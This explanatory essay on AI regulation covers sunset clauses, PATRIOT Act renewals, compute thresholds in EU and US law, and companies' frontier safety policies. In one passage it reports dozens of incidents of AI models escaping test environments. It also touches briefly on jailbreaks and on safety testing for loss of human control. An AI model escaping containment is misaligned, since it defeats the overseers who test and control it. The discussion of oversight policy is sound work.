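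American states have tried sunset clauses on a much larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, after lobbying by the campaign group Common Cause, and 36 states eventually had one. These laws set expiry dates for government bodies such as licensing boards, so each body would close unless the legislature reviewed and renewed it. In 1982 Common Cause counted about 1,500 reviews, in which states had abolished nearly one in five bodies, changed nearly one in three and renewed the rest with little or no change. By 1990, according to the political scientist Richard Kearney, twelve states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws.

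Texas kept its sunset law and gave the job of reviewing agencies to a permanent commission with its own staff. The commission reviews about 130 agencies, usually once every twelve years each. Since 1977 the legislature has abolished around 40 agencies outright and moved the work of roughly 50 more to other bodies.

These counts make the reviews look more drastic than they were, because many of the abolished bodies were small or inactive. In 2015 the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in forty years of a state ending licensing for an occupation. Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and started again in 2013. Licensed practitioners come to every hearing, while customers who would benefit from lower prices rarely do. The bodies that states changed are better evidence of learning than the ones they abolished, but the counts don't show whether the changes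 were improvements, or whether states without sunset laws made similar changes.

### The surveillance powers of the USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Some members, including Dick Armey, the Republican leader in the House, would not accept the new surveillance powers without an expiry date, so Congress set sixteen provisions to expire on 31 December 2005.

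| Date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| March 2006 | Made fourteen provisions permanent and renewed the other two until the end of 2009 |
| December 2009 to May 2011 | Passed four extensions, the last until June 2015 |
| June 2015 | Let the powers lapse briefly, then renewed them with new limits until December 2019 |
| November 2019 | Extended them to 15 March 2020 |
| March 2020 | Let them lapse |

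The two provisions that stayed temporary were the most disputed. One, Section 215, let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things" with an order from a secret surveillance court. The other allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to the next. From 2006 they shared an expiry date with a "lone wolf" power, which Congress had added in 2004 for foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group.

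The first deadline did produce evidence. In the 2006 renewal, Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the use of section 215 and national security letters, which let the FBI demand some records without a court order. In 2007 he reported that the FBI had misused the letters and had given Congress numbers that were too low. The power to issue the letters had no expiry date, but the sunset on other powers gave Congress the leverage to have it investigated.

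The later renewals show how little an expiry date achieves when the evidence is secret. In May 2006 the surveillance court began approving orders under section 215 for the phone records of most Americans, including whom they called and when. The Justice Department sent classified descriptions of the programme to the intelligence committees before the votes of 2010 and 2011, but the House committee did not pass the 2011 description on to other members. Many of those who voted for renewal did not know that section 215 was being used to collect these records.

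Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then examined the cases that officials had cited as successes. It reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the investigation. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that section 215 had never authorised the programme.

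The Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, wanted to renew the powers unchanged, but he could not get the votes before they expired on 1 June. The next day, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. Phone companies kept the records, and the National Security Agency (NSA) could make narrower requests for them. If the law had contained a review clause instead of a sunset, McConnell could have kept the old powers by blocking a vote. Evidence did change the rule, but it came from a leak rather than the renewal process.

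The narrower programme also did badly. In 2018 the NSA deleted all the call records it had collected under the programme, after finding that phone companies had sent it some that it had no authority to receive. It had stopped using the programme by early 2019. In February 2020 the oversight board reported that four years of collection had cost $100 million and led to fifteen intelligence reports, only two of which contained information the FBI did not already have. The administration had nevertheless asked Congress to renew the power permanently.

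The House voted 278 to 136 in March 2020 to end the phone programme and renew the other powers. The Senate did not vote in time, and all three powers lapsed on 15 March. In May the Senate passed its own version 80 to 16, with more protection for the people under surveillance. President Trump was angry about the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to his 2016 campaign. He threatened to veto the bill, and House leaders withdrew it. The inspector general had found seventeen significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to watch Page, but the FBI had made those applications under a different, permanent part of the law.

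Evidence therefore explains the end of the phone programme much better than it explains the 2020 lapse. Both chambers had voted to keep the roving wiretap power, but it expired anyway because of a dispute about another power. After the lapse, the FBI could still use the expired powers in investigations that had begun before 15 March 2020, and for crimes committed before then.

### Duties that start when AI can do the paperwork

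Lawmakers can also make a rule start or stop when a stated condition is met, instead of on a date.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) proposes such a condition for AI laws, an *automatability trigger*, which would delay a legal duty until AI tools can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable cost. O'Keefe and Frazier say they are on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that AI systems will make many regulations cheaper to follow. For example, an AI system could run safety tests on another model, watch for incidents and draft the reports that a regulator requires.

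Their example is a law against exporting a dangerous model's *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training, without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and that could help a person without advanced training in synthetic biology to make a pathogen, by raising the chance of success by 50% or halving the cost. Experts now do much of this testing by hand, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Under the sample clause in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, the law would start a month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test met four conditions:

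- It can tell whether the law covers a given model.
- It wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones.
- Every regulated firm can buy it on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily check.

The numbers are placeholders, but they show how hard the Secretary's job would be. By the rule of thumb for harmless trials, a test would have to catch about 300 dangerous models in a row before anyone could be confident that it missed fewer than 1%. Nobody has 300 independent models that are known to be dangerous in this way. A 1% false-positive rate could also mislead. If 10 models in 1,000 were dangerous, the test would flag about ten harmless models along with the ten dangerous ones. About half of its positive results would be wrong, so a developer could reasonably dispute one.

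The Secretary would decide in her "reasonable discretion", so she could take such doubts into account but could also put off deciding. The sample clause has no deadline, so the law would never take effect if she certified nothing. Companies that didn't want to be regulated would have a reason to dispute every test, and an AI developer among them would have little reason to build a cheap one. But O'Keefe and Frazier expect the trigger to create a market for compliance tools, and an outside supplier would profit from making the law take effect.

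A deeper problem is that this trigger depends on the cost of compliance and ignores the danger. Suppose compliance costs an industry 16 million a year at first, the cost halves every year, and the duty starts once the cost is below 5 million. The duty then starts after two years, when compliance costs 4 million. If the rule would prevent harm worth 10 million a year, it was already worth having after one year, when compliance cost 8 million. If it would prevent harm worth only 3 million a year, the duty starts too early. O'Keefe and Frazier recognise the risk that the duty starts too late, because AI that can cause serious harm may arrive before AI that can automate compliance.

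Some compliance costs will not fall much. An AI system that works only on computers can't guard a data centre, and no software can shorten a mandatory six-month wait before releasing a model's weights. The trigger is best suited to testing and reporting duties whose main drawback is their cost to small firms. It limits what every firm pays, whereas a threshold based on training compute mostly ensures that only rich firms pay. A final start date would prevent endless delay, but some firms might then face the high costs that the trigger was meant to spare them.

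### Laws that wait for a harm

Some of the automatic laws that Skladany proposes a legislature pass in advance would depend on how AI affects society. If jobs disappeared, they would bring in extra unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage. If employment grew, they would improve sick leave and cut subsidies to companies. Some measures would work on a sliding scale, with taxes on the wealthy rising as incomes became more unequal. For schools, the laws would limit children's access to AI if it harmed their education and increase public funding for it if it helped.

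The proposal does not name anyone to certify these conditions. A government statistics office could do it for total employment. The United States has used a trigger of this kind since 1970. A state must offer extra weeks of unemployment benefits when the share of insured workers claiming benefits reaches 5% and is at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. Once the extra benefits start or stop, they stay on or off for at least thirteen weeks, which prevents rapid switching.

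Even this well-defined trigger can fail. In a long slump, unemployment was also high in the previous two years, so states no longer meet the 120% test and the extra benefits stop while unemployment is still high. After the 2008 recession, Congress had to let states compare their unemployment with an earlier year. A statistics office can also come under pressure when its figures matter politically. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report.

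Certifying that AI caused job losses would be much harder. A trigger based on total unemployment could fire in an ordinary recession, while one based on AI's share would require an estimate of how many jobs there would have been without AI. Economists would disagree about that estimate, and companies might blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The cause matters little for unemployment benefits, since people who lose their jobs need help regardless, but a rule that restricts AI in response to job losses is justified only if AI caused them. Lawmakers would therefore need to name an independent panel and specify what it should do when the evidence is mixed.

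For catastrophic dangers, Skladany proposes bans that would start when a model reached a stated milestone, without waiting for harm. Legislators could still amend any of these laws before they took effect, which he considers an advantage. But it means neither companies nor the people the laws would protect can fully rely on the schedule.

### The delay of the EU's high-risk AI rules

EU lawmakers recently considered and rejected a start condition for the AI Act's *high-risk* rules. These rules cover AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers must meet requirements for data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The rules for sensitive uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later.

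Companies were supposed to be able to follow *harmonised standards*, technical specifications that create a legal presumption of compliance. The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would apply the rules. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) therefore proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other help. Under the wording reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), the rules would apply after the Commission adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available.

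According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing*, the rules for sensitive uses would have started six months after the Commission's decision, and those for products twelve months after it. Without a decision, they would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. These final dates avoided the main weakness of O'Keefe and Frazier's sample clause, because nobody could postpone the rules forever by failing to certify anything.

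The Commission would have certified a condition that it was partly responsible for meeting. Its own guidelines were among the support measures, so it could have started the rules without a full set of standards. Companies might then have argued that guidelines alone were not "adequate", and if the Commission had waited, consumer groups might have accused it of delaying a decision that was already justified.

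The Council replaced this mechanism with set dates in its negotiating position of March 2026, as CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* reported. Parliament adopted a broadly similar position later that month. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* explained that if they did not finish by 2 August, the original timetable would apply, probably before the standards and guidance were ready. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* described the law's publication on 24 July as last-minute. The law took effect three days later, six days before the old start date.

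The adopted text drops the condition that support measures be ready before the rules start, though its preamble urges the Commission to have them ready in time. The European Union instead fixed the start dates at the Commission's two latest possible dates, which delays the rules for sensitive uses by sixteen months and those for products by twelve. This gave companies dates they could plan around, and lawmakers gave up only the chance of an earlier start. For sensitive uses, an earlier start would have required the Commission to certify the support measures before June 2027.

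The delay was a response to evidence about whether companies and authorities were ready, rather than how dangerous high-risk AI systems are. The European Commission did no impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. It estimated that the whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million, but gave no matching estimate of the harm an earlier start might have prevented.

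Part of the delay's effect may be permanent. An AI system that is already on the market when the rules start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, and its provider can keep selling new units of the same model. Postponing the start by sixteen months therefore exempts another sixteen months' worth of products. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

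Lawmakers also used the same regulation to tighten the AI Act by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban exempts systems that have adequate safeguards and are not intended for those purposes. The preamble cites the duty to keep the Act's list of banned practices under review and the spread of "nudification" apps. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, a year before the first of the delayed rules. If the standards for those rules are still missing in late 2027, lawmakers will again have to choose between letting the rules start without them and delaying the rules further.

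## Legal thresholds based on training compute

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models start at a threshold of *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. California and New York use the same measure in their laws on frontier models. Training compute is a *proxy*, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the danger lawmakers worry about.

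### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, whereas a capability evaluation requires a model to test. For most language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of *tokens*, the words and word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. An outsider can check the figure from the hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second take about a month to reach 10²⁵ operations, and it is hard to hide that many chips or their electricity use.

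Compute also used to be a good guide to what a model could do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when EU officials drafted the AI Act, 90% to 99% of all training compute went to *pre-training*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. More pre-training reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now get much of their improvement by training models further on reasoning problems, having large models write training text, or teaching a small model to imitate a large one. These methods can use a lot of compute that regulators' counting rules often miss.

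### What each threshold triggers

| Law | Threshold | What a developer must do above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks |
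| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar duties for large developers from January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident |

New York's legislature first passed a version that also required a training cost above $100 million, then adopted California's definition. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law.

None of the three laws in the table blocks a release just because a model crosses a threshold. California doesn't set a standard for the plans. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, developers only have to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

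The laws also differ in which computing they count. California's law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and reward) or other major changes to the model. The AI Act's preamble also includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data. A company that uses a large model to write textbooks for training a small one would have to count that computing in Europe, but could argue that it doesn't count in California.

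### How a fixed number loosens

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated how quickly the required compute falls. The researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They assumed that a model's capability is *k* × log *F* + *b*, where *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* reflects the quality of the training methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

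If the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. The compute required would drop below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about fifteen months.

The estimate depends heavily on which of Meta's model families supplies *k*:

| Family used to find *k* | Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after two years for what took 10²⁶ |
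|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 4 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| LLaMA | 5 times | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Average of all three | 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20 times | 2.5 × 10²³ |

When statistical error is also included, the yearly fall could be anywhere from zero to a factor of 50. Ho and his co-authors are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure, and they had too little data to check whether methods improve at the same rate for large and small training runs. Still, every row of the table ends below 10²⁵, so the general conclusion is more robust than the estimate of six.

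By the same estimates, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year with no extra compute. A company that stayed just under the 10²⁶ threshold could therefore get more than half of the yearly improvement. In two years, its models would improve by slightly more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave the first good evidence that this matters in practice. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders' estimates had usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from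 Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which California also counts.

These models therefore seem to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, and SB 53 requires no report when Anthropic releases one. This has little practical effect on Anthropic, which publishes such reports anyway. Anthropic may also still count as a frontier developer, since one model above the compute threshold is enough, and a reply to the LessWrong post points out that "most" leaves room for its largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. But a rival that matched the other Claude models and never trained anything larger would have no duties under SB 53, even though no legislator decided to exempt it.

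GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. SB 53 is the kind of process rule that Casper and his co-authors wanted. But it requires no evidence about models below the threshold, so as the threshold loosens, lawmakers learn less about whether to change it.

### Cheaper hardware and harmless models

A fixed compute threshold can also become too strict. Chips improve, so the same money buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). At that rate, a training run that costs $50 million today would cost about $13 million in five years. Companies are also spending more. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that SB 53 could gradually reach many more developers than the few rich companies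 it was written for.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10²⁶. Many of those models will be ordinary by then. A model adds little risk if anyone can already download a stronger one, however much compute went into training it. Some developers will also exceed these thresholds because their methods are inefficient, or because they are building a system, such as a video generator, that needs a lot of compute but can't explain how to culture a virus.

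When a compute threshold misses dangerous models and covers harmless ones, lawmakers can't fix both errors by raising or lowering it. Suppose that in 2028 one company uses 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, while another uses 3 × 10²⁵ to train a model that can't. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers only the harmless model. Lowering it enough to cover the dangerous model also brings in many more harmless ones, and raising it enough to exempt the harmless model leaves the dangerous one even further below the threshold.

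Epoch AI concludes from its projections that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that rises automatically, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would suit a small regulator with a fixed budget, but it loosens even faster than a fixed threshold because it rises while the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls.

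A formula could instead lower the threshold automatically, say by a factor of six each year. Bennear and Wiener's test counts against this because nobody has good enough data to set the rate, so someone has to look at the evidence and choose the threshold. After two years, a threshold of 10²⁶ should still be 10²⁶ if the true rate is at the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, but 4 × 10²² if it is at the top.

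### The European Commission's two powers

In Europe, the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware mean that it no longer reflects the state of the art. The Commission does this by *delegated act*, a regulation it writes under authority delegated by lawmakers. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. The Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators in the same way. This is much faster than passing a law, but the Commission has no deadline to begin.

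The threshold is still 10²⁵ operations, as it was when the Act took effect in August 2024. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, an ability that needed 10²⁵ operations then needs about 1.5 × 10²³ now. Keeping the threshold unchanged has therefore exempted a wide range of models whose abilities would have required enough compute to be covered in 2024. This doesn't prove the Commission should have acted, because a model with the abilities of a 2024 chatbot may not be worth regulating.

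The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act lists the evidence the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and how many people use it. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months. Developers above the threshold can also argue that their model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, so individual decisions can override the threshold in either direction.

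Designation looks like the better remedy for an efficient and dangerous model, because the Commission can act on what that model does without bringing in hundreds of others. It does not appear to have used this power on any model below 10²⁵. One difficulty is identifying such models, because companies have to notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold, so it hears first about models it doesn't need to designate. It can request technical documents on smaller general-purpose models, but someone has to suspect a problem before it asks.

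### California's annual recommendations

Nobody in California can change the state's compute threshold quickly. Under the text reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It sends its report to the legislature, which can ignore the recommendations.

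Lawmakers twice considered letting state officials change which models or developers the law covered. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with approval from a new board. An early version of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. An analysis for the California Assembly (2025) lists the removal of that power among several changes made to satisfy opponents. The sponsors also dropped compulsory audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The slow procedure was thus a political concession, and nobody had shown that an agency would misuse the faster one.

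SB 53 requires the department to take account of similar thresholds in federal and international rules, and to consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. The department should also prefer definitions that are simple, that let a developer know in advance whether the law will apply, and that an outsider can verify. Compute does well on all three preferences and capability tests do badly, so the department has good reason to keep a compute threshold even if it recommends lowering it.

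The department has less than a month to use Kaplan's figures in its first report. It stopped accepting public comments in June 2026, six months before he revealed how little compute Anthropic's models had used, but it can still use the figures because it has a duty to assess recent evidence. If the legislature then passed an ordinary bill during 2027, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028, more than two years after SB 53 became law. On the sixfold estimate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would by then take about 2 × 10²⁴.

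Other pressures may change the law sooner. In November 2026, after dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments, Newsom's administration recommended state safety standards, compulsory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature adopted these proposals but kept the current definition of a frontier model, a developer below 10²⁶ operations would be exempt from testing as well as paperwork, and an outdated threshold would do much more harm.

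### Testing the model or measuring the company

Regulators could instead set thresholds based on what models can do, as AI companies already do in their own safety policies. Such a law would cover a capable model trained with little compute and exempt a weak one trained with a lot, but it would also have to specify the test in detail. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that letting an AI agent use more compute during a test changes both its measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A developer that wanted to stay below a legal capability threshold could therefore test its model with little compute, unless the regulator set the amount.

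Capability tests also come late, since a model can be stolen or used inside the company before they are finished. Duties to secure the model need to start earlier, when its planned compute is one of the few things a regulator can know.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits on *pretraining loss*, a score for how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to go below agreed limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better methods lower the loss just as more compute does, so a limit on loss would not loosen as methods improve, as a compute threshold does. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly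 in what they can do.

Lawmakers can also base thresholds on a company's finances. Revenue appears in ordinary accounts, and a rich company can afford to comply. In 2025 Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested combining compute, training cost, test results, revenue and research spending, with example thresholds of $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. However, revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a company may have a very capable model before it has many customers. A threshold for the cost of a single training run is even worse, because the cost of reaching a given ability falls quickly. If methods improve sixfold and chips 1.3-fold each year, that cost falls almost eightfold each year, and a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1.6 million two years later.

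### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduced a proposed law that would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Under the full text (Anthropic, 2026), these companies would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up any of these. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, which an independent evaluator would review publicly.

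Anthropic also wants a government to be able to block or deter dangerous releases, and offers several ways to limit that power. One would let an agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, rather than on its own view of the danger. Another would require the agency to go to court. An agency would review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, and lawmakers might later add a capability threshold as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. The text does not make clear whether the agency could change the criteria itself. If it could only advise, the proposal would have the same weakness as California's law.

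The lower compute threshold makes more sense since Kaplan's statement, because a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Anthropic presumably knew this in June, when legislators and outside researchers did not. But if the estimate of sixfold annual growth is right, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ keeps it useful for only about fifteen months longer, so the annual review matters more than the initial threshold.

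David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a 10²⁵ threshold would burden smaller developers and favour rich ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Four days later, Kaplan's figures showed that some leading models had used less than a tenth of that amount. Sacks's concern about small companies would be serious if the rule used compute alone, but Anthropic's version exempts anyone below both financial thresholds.

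The law applies only to developers that meet both a compute condition and a financial one, so a developer that misses either is exempt. A small company that trained a dangerous model with little compute could be exempt on both grounds. Letting the agency designate individual developers or models, as the Commission can, would close much of this gap.

### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the best case for keeping training compute as a measure. It argues that regulators should use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, through notification, evaluations and risk assessments, and that the results should then help determine which safeguards a developer needs. Regulators would update the threshold and add other measures over time.

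A compute threshold that only triggers testing can be useful even if it catches many harmless models. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold pays for a round of tests, after which the regulator can leave the model alone. If each round cost $10,000, the ceiling in O'Keefe and Frazier's sample clause, testing even 306 models would cost about $3 million. At $1 million each, it would cost about $300 million, spread over several years and paid mostly by companies that had already spent far more on training. Missing a dangerous model could cost much more than that, so the threshold should be low. The case for a low threshold would be much weaker if crossing it led to a ban or an expensive safeguard, because every harmless model caught would then be a real loss.

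But a low threshold cannot stay useful forever. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a regulator would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ operations to about 5 × 10²³ after three years to keep catching the same ability. By then it would cover a great many ordinary models and lose most of its value as an easy filter. Compute seems worth keeping for now as a reason to test a model, provided that a regulator can lower the threshold within months and order tests of models below it. The Commission has both powers, while California's Department of Technology can only report to the legislature.

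## How capability thresholds work in AI companies' safety policies

Ordering a test is useful only if someone has decided what should follow from the result. Since 2023, AI companies have tried to decide this in advance in *frontier safety policies*, which describe how they will handle severe risks from their most capable models. These policies are built from if-then commitments. Capability thresholds take more judgement to apply than compute thresholds, because the developer has to decide whether what the model can do counts as the ability described in the policy.

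### One commitment from threat to safeguard

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI starts its commitment on biological and chemical weapons with a *threat model*, an account of who might cause the harm and how. OpenAI worries that terrorists without state backing will use an AI model to make a known type of weapon. It counts harm as severe if the harm kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

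The company then defines the ability that would make such an attack more likely. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year matters because small gains can add up across models. OpenAI gives no figure for "meaningful", but suppose it means doubling a novice's chance of success, which was 1 in 1,000 with the tools of 2021, and each year's new model raises that chance by half. The second model would cross the threshold, but if each model were compared only with the one before it, none ever would, even after ten years, when the chance would be almost 6%.

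OpenAI next evaluates the model's capabilities, using a version that rarely refuses requests to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. It starts with automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that would indicate the model may have reached the threshold. The biology tests cover five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent. If the results leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive," such as a laboratory study or a trial by outside experts.

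The automated tests are better at ruling a danger out than at confirming it. A model that can't explain why a laboratory procedure failed probably can't coach a novice through it, but a model that can explain the failure may still be little help to a novice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for Californian and EU law, makes the same point about some of its tests. OpenAI also treats the result of any single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. There is a wide range between a model that fails the easy tests and one that has demonstrably helped a novice, and nobody knows whether models in that range are dangerous. OpenAI has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it, which is called *precautionary activation*.

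OpenAI's staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose members are appointed by the company's leaders for a year at a time. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for more evidence, but it only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

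If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI lists the ways the harm could happen and chooses safeguards for each. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests and resist *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting around its restrictions), monitor what people ask for, or limit access to people it trusts. It must also protect the model's weights from theft. The advisory group then judges whether these measures would "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that also has no numerical definition.

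OpenAI therefore chooses the threat, writes the tests, sets the pass mark and judges its own safeguards. Skladany objects to if-then commitments in general for this reason, and defining capabilities more precisely would not resolve the objection.

### AI Safety Levels and their retreat

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first proposed safety policies based on capability thresholds. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

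Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for greater hazards. ASL-1 covered systems with no catastrophic potential, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training a model that reached ASL-3.

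The biosafety analogy was weak at the upper levels because nobody knew which safeguards would contain an AI model much more capable than any in existence. NIH could describe a P4 laboratory in detail in 1976 because engineers already knew how to build airtight cabinets. AI developers also discover a model's hazards only after creating it, whereas a biologist can choose a laboratory to suit a known microbe.

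The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company moved away from the analogy in steps. In October 2024 it stopped using ASLs to classify models and used them only for groups of safeguards, so that a model could need stricter measures for one ability without needing them for everything. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to have tests for the next level ready by the time it built models at the current one, reasoning that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. In February 2026 it stopped defining the safeguards for future models as a fixed list, which it had found "overly rigid". Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for protections it already has in place.

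### Three current designs

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | Four capability thresholds, with no fixed safety levels above them |
| Before release | Safeguards against misuse for a High model | Safeguards that bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level | ASL-3 protections or better for a model that could help make weapons |
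| During development | Halt at Critical until safeguards exist | Adequate protection of the weights | No general duty to halt |
| Review of the policy | At least once a year | Periodically | Continual, with no set date |

Of OpenAI's two levels, High is for models that make existing threats significantly worse, and Critical is for models that create a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can run a whole attack against a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

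The High threshold mainly requires safeguards before release, although OpenAI must also protect the model's weights during development. If a model is High in cybersecurity, large-scale internal use also requires safeguards, in case the model itself misbehaves. The Critical threshold applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. At that threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

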